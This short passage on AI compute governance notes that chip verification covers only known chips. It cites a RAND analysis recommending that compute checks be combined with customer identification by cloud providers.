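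Verification also covers only the chips the verifier knows about. To find the others, governments would have to track chip sales, inspect data centers or require cloud companies to identify their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis that recommends combining checks on computation with such customer identification.
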